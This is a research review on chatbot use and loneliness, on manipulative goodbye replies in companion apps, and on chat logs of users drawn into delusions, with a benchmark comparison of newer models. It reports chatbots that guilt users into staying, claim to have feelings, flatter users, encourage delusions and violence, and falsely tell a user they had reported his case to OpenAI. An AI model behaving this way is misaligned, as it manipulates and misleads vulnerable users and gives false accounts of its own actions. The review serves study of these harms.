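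Participants felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days went on, but personalisation made no detectable difference to either trend. It also didn't make people regret sharing information or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 SD, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Repeated use seemed to matter more than personalisation, but every group had a chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the change over time the chatbots caused. People whose chatbot had memory or wasn't personalised became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had the survey profile did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a survey feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, though they didn't test this explanation.

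Akbulut and colleagues recruited a general online sample, and the chatbot had only five days to learn about each person. The memory group did accept more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, and the amount of personal information they revealed grew faster from day to day. Both comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If people do tell a chatbot more because it remembers them, a model trained on their ratings would also have more information about which replies each person rates highly.

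## Trials of chatbot use, loneliness and emotional dependence

Akbulut and colleagues' study had no group without a chatbot. Researchers can fill this gap by giving some people a chatbot and others a different activity, which shows what happens to people who start chatting because a researcher asked them to. They can also take chatbots away from established users, which shows what happens to those who agree to stop.

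These studies usually measure loneliness separately from contact with other people, since someone who often sees others can still feel lonely. Some also measure emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that the user becomes distressed without it or neglects other people.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the trials that added a chatbot. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some got an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever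 they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The random assignment can show only whether the versions or topics differed in their effects. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those given either voice version ended the study a little less lonely and less dependent than those given text. Those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics.

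Even these comparisons are less reliable than they look. People chatted for 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes by text, so the voice probably made them chat longer. Someone who chats for four minutes a day is therefore a light user in the expressive-voice group but a typical one in the text group, so comparing the two partly undoes the randomisation.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so this is only a correlation, and a fairly weak one. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of −0.22 between time spent with the chatbot and the change in contact with other people, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the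 variation in that change.

Phang and colleagues also show how easily such correlations can be misread. People who had little contact with others at the start used the chatbot slightly more, and people who used it more tended to lose contact. But those who started with the least contact gained a little on average, rather than losing the most, as the two correlations might lead one to expect. The researchers suggest regression to the mean as the likely explanation. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably be closer to her normal level a month later, whatever she does in between.

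Some participant characteristics were associated with worse outcomes. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the trial than others who had started equally lonely. Older participants and those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent at the end, and women had less contact with other people than men did. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people would have fared worse anyway.

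One of these associations comes closer to an experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent at the end. However, this was one of many comparisons the researchers explored, so it could be a chance result.

Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 39% finished. People who found the chatbot pointless or upsetting may have been among those who left.

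### A few users with most of the emotional conversations

In the other half of their study, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Using classifiers meant that no employee had to read the conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

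A trial of ordinary users will include very few of the users of most concern. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a random sample of 981 users would include one or two of them, and an average over the whole sample could hide either serious harm or great benefit to them.

Most of the heavy users did not become more emotional in their conversations over time. A small group did, but Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the model or something in the users' lives, such as a divorce.

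### Three weeks with Replika

Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a chatbot with doing something else. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with their social lives and the support they get) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

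The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end. With 155 people, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more. It is good evidence against a large effect on the average person over three weeks, but it could easily have missed a small one.

People who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it as humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly positive. But seeing Replika as humanlike had no detectable link with scores on the separate social health questionnaire, so people who liked the chatbot may simply have given it more credit.

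Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the games group. Word games are a demanding comparison, since millions of people play them daily by choice. Researchers also paid the participants to try Replika, and such users may be less likely to become attached than people who seek it out.

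### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, randomly assigning them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

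People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group (*p* = 0.028, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD). Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference was 0.16 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30. The effect evidently persisted, but the intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown.

The two-week group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt better supported (by 0.10 SD). Their working hours did not change noticeably. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably during or after the ban.

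These results are surprising because most participants didn't use ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants replace small exchanges people would otherwise have while getting something done. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI. However, only about 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people like this, and 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

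The difference in payments complicates the comparison. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI, while those in the one-day group could earn $5.71. This probably helps explain why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the loneliest people in the one-day group were less likely to drop out than the rest, the two-week group would look better by comparison. The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

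Participants' expectations are harder to control for, because people know when they have given up AI for two weeks. They may have guessed that the researchers hoped for less loneliness, or made an effort to see friends because they were in a study. Giving the comparison group a one-day ban reduces this problem but does not remove it.

One result suggests that some answers reflected expectations. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group (by 0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no detectable difference in messages, sessions or time. The self-reports may still have been right, because the records left out other assistants and the estimates were imprecise. But a much smaller bias in the answers about loneliness could account for a difference of 0.10 SD.

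However, if participants had been trying to please the researchers, they would presumably also have reported better moods, and they didn't. The effect on contact with other people also grew day by day, which fits a gradual change in habits better than a desire to please.

The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (*p* = 0.02), but was unrelated to how much they used AI each day (*p* = 0.97). Years of use may have changed whom people turn to for help, or early adopters may differ from newer users in age, job or personality. The lack of a link with daily use is not very reassuring, because participants estimated their own usage time and nobody in the trial was a light user.

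This last point may help reconcile the trials' results. Fang and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day on average, so giving them access was a smaller change than taking AI away from Zhao and colleagues' participants, which also interrupted established habits. The Replika trial was too small to detect an effect of 0.10 SD in either direction.

### A year on Character.AI

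Trials lasting a few weeks can't show what happens to someone who talks with a companion chatbot for a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start generally still did. They also tended to use chatbots more for companionship and to tell them more about themselves.

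In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person (a standardised association of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human company and so reduce well-being. They estimate that spending less time with others accounts for an association of only −0.02 between intensity of use and well-being.

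Participants reported their time with other people only at the follow-up, so the survey can't show whether that time fell after chatbot use increased. Something else, such as losing a job, could have increased chatbot use and reduced both time with others and well-being. Character.AI users may also have had less company than other people long before they joined.

A separate problem is that 63% of participants didn't return. Most had left the survey platform, but heavy users and people with high well-being were less likely to return. In a hypothetical example, half of heavy users and half of light users are happy at the start, so use and happiness are unrelated.

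| Group of 100 people | Share who return | Number who return |
|---|---|---|
| Light users, unhappy | 60% | 60 |
| Light users, happy | 40% | 40 |
| Heavy users, unhappy | 40% | 40 |
| Heavy users, happy | 20% | 20 |

Among those who return, 40% of light users are happy, compared with 33% of heavy users. Dropout alone has created a link between heavy use and unhappiness. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start and applied a standard correction for dropout, which should remove much of this bias. But the correction depends on assumptions about why people left, and the association to be explained is small.

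The sample was also limited to people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so it excluded anyone who tried it, felt better or worse, and left within two weeks.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

Companies that sell companion chatbots usually earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what happens when a user tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, in which GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

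Replies counted as manipulative if, for example, the chatbot objected that the user was leaving too soon, implied that the departure would hurt it, or hinted at something interesting still to come. Such replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. There were none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to respond this way. The audit can't show whether the other companies wrote these tactics into their products or the models learned them from fiction or user feedback.

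De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. Each person got one of six replies and could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
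| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protest that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other tactics made some people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. In another of the team's experiments, these tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

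An extra minute or so is a small harm, and these participants had used the chatbot for only a quarter of an hour. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) predicts that such tactics will hold people longer if they are already attached to the chatbot, because they may feel responsible for it. This is plausible, but he proposes it as a hypothesis for future experiments.

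Attached users probably encounter manipulative replies to goodbyes more often. In two of the datasets De Freitas and colleagues examined, about 12% of all conversations included a goodbye, but the share could exceed 50% among the longest conversations. Across the five apps that used manipulative replies, an average of 37% of goodbyes received one. At that rate, such replies would appear in about 4% of all conversations and 19% of the longest ones.

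### Reactions to the loss of GPT-4o

Distress when a chatbot is unavailable partly defines emotional dependence, and OpenAI unintentionally tested for it by withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many others, particularly paying users, objected mainly to losing the choice of model.

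The protest continued through the final retirement. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Users wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because of the relationships they had built with it, but they also argued that its replacements were inadequate and that OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports that users often called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", although its title indicates that the models' empathy did not change.

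These posts can't show how common such attachment was. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate. Surveys suggest that strong attachment is much more typical of companion apps. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Replika users rated themselves closer to their AI companion than to a close friend, and only a close family member ranked higher. De Freitas reports that ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships. He also describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which users showed stronger signs of loss in response to Replika's removal of erotic role-play than to the switch to GPT-5.

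Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues went two weeks without any AI assistant and did not feel detectably worse. But the trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded most of those who would have mourned GPT-4o, so its result does not necessarily contradict the GPT-4o protests.

Users' grief shows that a company can hurt attached users by changing or withdrawing a product, even if every earlier conversation helped them. It doesn't prove that the relationship was harmful, since people also grieve for a dog that did them good.

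### Short-term relief and treatment

The strongest evidence that companion chatbots help is about the minutes after a conversation. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, summarised in his review, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking with a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. The relief recurred each day for a week but did not build up.

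In a hypothetical example, a woman's loneliness score might fall from 50 to 42 after each evening's chat and return to 50 by the next day. A survey at the end of the month would show no improvement, even though she had felt less lonely on 30 evenings.

A chatbot may still relieve loneliness less than a person does. De Freitas describes a trial in which texting daily with another participant, chosen at random, reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. However, in a six-week study, a wellness companion app improved students' well-being and made them feel more connected to their university, compared with students who did not get the app.

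In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) accept that chatbots can briefly improve mood and reduce loneliness. But they argue that the warmth and apparent empathy behind these benefits can also lead people to rely on a chatbot as if it were a friend. They also argue that developers should present chatbots as tools that support human relationships.

Chatbots built for therapy have better evidence of lasting benefit. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile randomly gave 70 students either Woebot, which delivered scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group than in the e-book group, but there was no such difference in anxiety.

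Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, generates replies with a language model trained on therapeutic conversations that experts wrote. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among depressed participants who used Therabot, and by 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. Therabot users also improved more in anxiety and in worries about eating and weight.

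This trial is unusual because it recruited people with mental health problems instead of a general sample. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in if a reply was unsafe, and the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic. The result supports the use of supervised chatbots built for treatment, but it is much weaker evidence about depressed people who confide in ChatGPT or a companion app on their own.

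### Whether lonely people are affected differently

The same amount of chatbot use could harm lonely people more than others, or help them more. Or it could affect everyone equally, but lonely people could use chatbots more. The four-week trial provides some direct evidence for this last possibility. People who started out lonelier had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and those with less human contact used it longer. The second link was very weak (a correlation of −0.09), perhaps because everyone had the same daily minimum.

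The evidence on susceptibility is mixed. Fang and colleagues found that assigned personal conversations were associated with less human contact afterwards among people who already had little. But people who were already dependent on chatbots ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the assigned chatbot could already have affected it. They also tested many such combinations, and neither result is firm.

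Guingrich and Graziano planned in advance to compare more and less vulnerable users. They split the Replika group into 31 people with more mental health conditions, loneliness and neuroticism and lower self-esteem and social health, and 47 with fewer of these problems. The two subgroups reported effects of similar size on their social lives (*p* = 0.40). With so few people, the test would usually have missed any difference smaller than about 0.65 SD. It also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it couldn't distinguish a group that Replika mostly helped from one it mostly harmed.

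Therabot helped people with depression, but its trial had no healthy participants for comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the effect of giving up AI depended on past use, but not whether it depended on how lonely people were at the start. Even if they had compared the lonelier half of their sample with the other half, they could have reliably detected only a difference in effect of at least about 0.25 SD, two and a half times the average effect.

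Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD with the same design would take about 4,000 people. The trial would also need to recruit people who use chatbots for company, including some who wouldn't give them up for $40 a week.

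## Chat logs of people drawn into delusions

The Therabot trial excluded anyone who was actively psychotic, and researchers can't ethically try to give volunteers a delusion. To learn how a chatbot might contribute to one, they have to study the chat logs of people who have already developed one.

The American diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over a long exchange. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

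### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

The researchers advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026. They got further logs from the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, that they couldn't process or that showed no sign of delusions.

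Some of the conversations began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another asked for help with a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One believed that AI was conscious and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

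The researchers read samples of the logs and then defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fit each kind, and scores above a threshold counted as a match.

By this count, the chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and they did so in 18 of the 19 logs. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot described the user or the user's ideas as highly significant. One chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. Where the logs named the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

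The chatbots also claimed abilities they lacked, such as taking actions outside the conversation. The study has no reliable rate for these claims because Gemini agreed with human raters on them barely more often than chance would predict (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The other rates may well be too high. Human raters checked ten random messages for each of the 28 descriptions. Gemini had found a match in 49 of these 280 cases, but most of the raters saw one in only 25. The researchers also report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but they counted messages that only restated what the user had said, as a good listener might. A few people dominate the totals, since one participant supplied 31% of all the messages and two supplied 48%.

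Some replies were dangerous regardless of how common they were. The researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as violent and confirmed 82 in which users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbot discouraged violence in about 17% of these cases. It encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the study's introduction and graph, but in 17% according to another passage. One man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he bring her back first and then take revenge with her beside him.

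### Claims of feeling and longer conversations

Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They continued over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but these differences alone don't prove it.

The calculation can't show this, because it compares messages at the same relative point in their conversations. A message halfway through a 40-message conversation has 20 messages left, and one halfway through an 80-message conversation has 40. At any given relative point, the number of remaining messages depends only on the conversation's length. The result therefore means that romantic messages and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. Such messages may prolong a conversation, or people who want a romance may talk longer anyway.

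In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. This is consistent with the chatbot following the user's lead, although an earlier chatbot message may have encouraged the user.

### The limits of a sample chosen for harm

The study can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, because nobody knows how many users its 19 participants came from. It also has no comparison group, so it can't show that claims of sentience cause delusions.

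Suppose a million people talk with chatbots for hours every day, and 95% of their logs contain claims of sentience. Suppose also that 100 of these people become delusional for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. About 95 of them will have seen such claims. A researcher who collected only those 100 people's logs would find a proportion close to the real study's 18 out of 19, even though the claims did no harm in this example.

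A better test would compare these logs with those of equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots had claimed to be sentient to far fewer of the healthy users, that would suggest a link between such claims and delusions. It still wouldn't show which one leads to the other, because someone who already believes that a chatbot is alive will talk to it in ways that draw out such claims.

The logs are much better evidence of what chatbots do once someone is delusional than of how the delusion began. Moore and colleagues show that widely used products encouraged delusions and sometimes violence, which is a failure whether or not the delusion began with the chatbot.

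### Allan Brooks and the false reports to OpenAI

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent 300 hours on the conversation over about three weeks.

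Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

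Brooks escaped the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags". Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation.

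Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about the severe psychological effect on him. In its first personal reply, the team explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. When he objected, he received a general message about mistakes chatbots make. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

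OpenAI had already published automated classifiers from its research with MIT that could have caught the problem. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages from the transcripts. According to Futurism, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

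These percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for ordinary users. A classifier that also flagged most harmless conversations would be useless for detecting problems. A company could easily make this comparison, since it has its users' conversations.

The transcripts are strong evidence that ChatGPT supplied much of the content of Brooks's beliefs and kept reinforcing them. They can't show what would have happened to him that month without ChatGPT. But he gave up the beliefs once he found contrary evidence, which is unusual for a delusion in the psychiatric sense.

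### Cases with drugs, lost sleep and symptoms of mania

Other cases have several possible causes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of talking with a chatbot, he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine, a drug that can itself make the world feel unreal.

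Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a more detailed clinical case in *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025). Their patient was a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone without sleep. She had rapid speech and racing thoughts, which are also symptoms of mania. The chatbot encouraged her beliefs and reassured her, "You're not crazy."

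Her delusions resolved in hospital with antipsychotic medication. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped the medication and restarted the stimulant while still using chatbots heavily. All of these could have contributed to the relapse, so the case can't show how much the chatbot mattered.

Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the patient records of a large Danish psychiatric service and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. The count probably misses many cases, because psychiatrists who don't ask about chatbots will seldom write about them. It may also include patients who would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

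### How a false belief could build up

A psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, *folie à deux*, gave its name to the best-known theory of these spirals. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a chatbot and a user can strengthen the same belief in turn:

1. A user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are deliberately leaving him out.
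2. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats the suspicion as reasonable and explains it fluently and confidently.
3. The user takes the reply as independent confirmation. He becomes surer of the suspicion, and perhaps more attached to the chatbot that understands him.
4. His next message states the suspicion more strongly and becomes part of the text from which the chatbot generates its reply.
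5. The chatbot's next reply goes further too. Meanwhile, he may be spending less time with people who would disagree.

The researchers expect people with mental illness to be at greater risk, but they didn't measure this in patients. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so one validating reply may influence them more. Many are also isolated, which gives them more time with a chatbot and fewer people to contradict it.

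They tested part of the theory with 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the employee saying that the team hadn't invited them to lunch. They prompted the employee to show different degrees of paranoia and the chatbot to take on one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoid. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

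The simulation had no formula for updating beliefs, because language models wrote both sides. But the researchers afterwards estimated how far each side's paranoia predicted the other's next message:

user's paranoia = 0.374 × chatbot's previous paranoia + other terms

chatbot's paranoia = 0.450 × user's previous paranoia + other terms

The other terms include the speaker's own earlier paranoia. If these coefficients are in rating points, a chatbot reply that is 2 points more paranoid than expected raises the paranoia rating of the user's next message by 0.75 points. That raises the rating of the chatbot's next reply by 0.34 points and of the following user message by 0.13. The effect of a single unexpected increase therefore fades. For paranoia to keep climbing, much of each speaker's earlier paranoia must also carry over into their later messages, or new increases must keep occurring.

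In the simulation, GPT-4o mini adapted to a paranoid conversation partner. This provides little evidence about people, since the "user" was the same model following a prompt. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this and describe much of their theory as speculative.

### Whether a rational user could be misled

Brooks and Torres both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept spiralling into delusion. To examine whether this must reflect poor reasoning, Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

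In one of their examples, a woman is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she believes that they are dangerous, the more often she says so. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Vaccines are in fact safe, and each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time and to danger 40% of the time. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she updates the odds that vaccines are dangerous as follows:

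new odds = old odds × 1.5, if the reply suggests danger

new odds = old odds ÷ 1.5, if the reply suggests safety

An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot instead supports whatever the user has just said, even if it has to invent the evidence. If 60% of replies are sycophantic, the user's opinion starts to affect the evidence they get.

| Replies suggesting danger so far | Her belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance the next reply suggests danger, impartial chatbot | Same chance, 60% sycophantic chatbot |
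|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 58% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 62% |

At the start, even the sycophantic chatbot is slightly more likely to point her towards the truth than away from it. After a single misleading reply, it is more likely to point her away from it. She reaches 99% confidence in the false belief once she has had 12 more replies suggesting danger than safety.

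Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

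Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. When the woman voices her fear, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence suggests danger, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot.

A user who was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who judged from its replies how sycophantic it was, also spiralled much less often. She was most at risk from moderate sycophancy, because constant agreement was easy to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled her more than one that made things up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias.

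The user in this model is rational only in a narrow sense. The unwarned user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. Even the warned user never asks a friend or looks anything up, although Brooks came to see that his beliefs were false by checking them this way. The model also describes someone who would change her mind if the evidence changed, whereas a psychiatric delusion persists despite contrary evidence. The model may therefore be better at explaining how healthy people become convinced of something false than at explaining psychosis.

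### Newer models in the same conversations

Early tests of whether chatbots reinforce delusions used invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a fully simulated study, found that many of the models it tested confirmed delusions. Luke Nicholls and colleagues (2026) at the City University of New York used one long simulated conversation and graded 200 replies by hand. Nicholls told 404 Media that some companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, had "put real effort" into reducing the problem.

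*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations from 18 of the people in the log study. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or, for a few categories, had discouraged harm. They gave each new model part of the original conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and GPT-5.1 judged the model's reply. That reply was left out when the test moved on to the user's next message, so the new model never influenced what the user wrote.

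| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed feelings or consciousness | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, high reasoning | 19.8% | 24.2% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

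Every new model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots, but this is partly regression to the mean, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original replies were bad. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when retested. The test also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory, which may have made the original conversations worse.

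GPT-4o's second result, 36.7%, is therefore a fairer starting point, and the fall to 1.2% for GPT-5.4 is still very large. Newer models weren't always better, however, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. When Qwen's model reasoned before answering, it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

Longer conversations weakened the safeguards. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Many participants had conversations of over 1,000 messages, so a test with 20 messages may make a model look safer than it is in the conversations of most concern.

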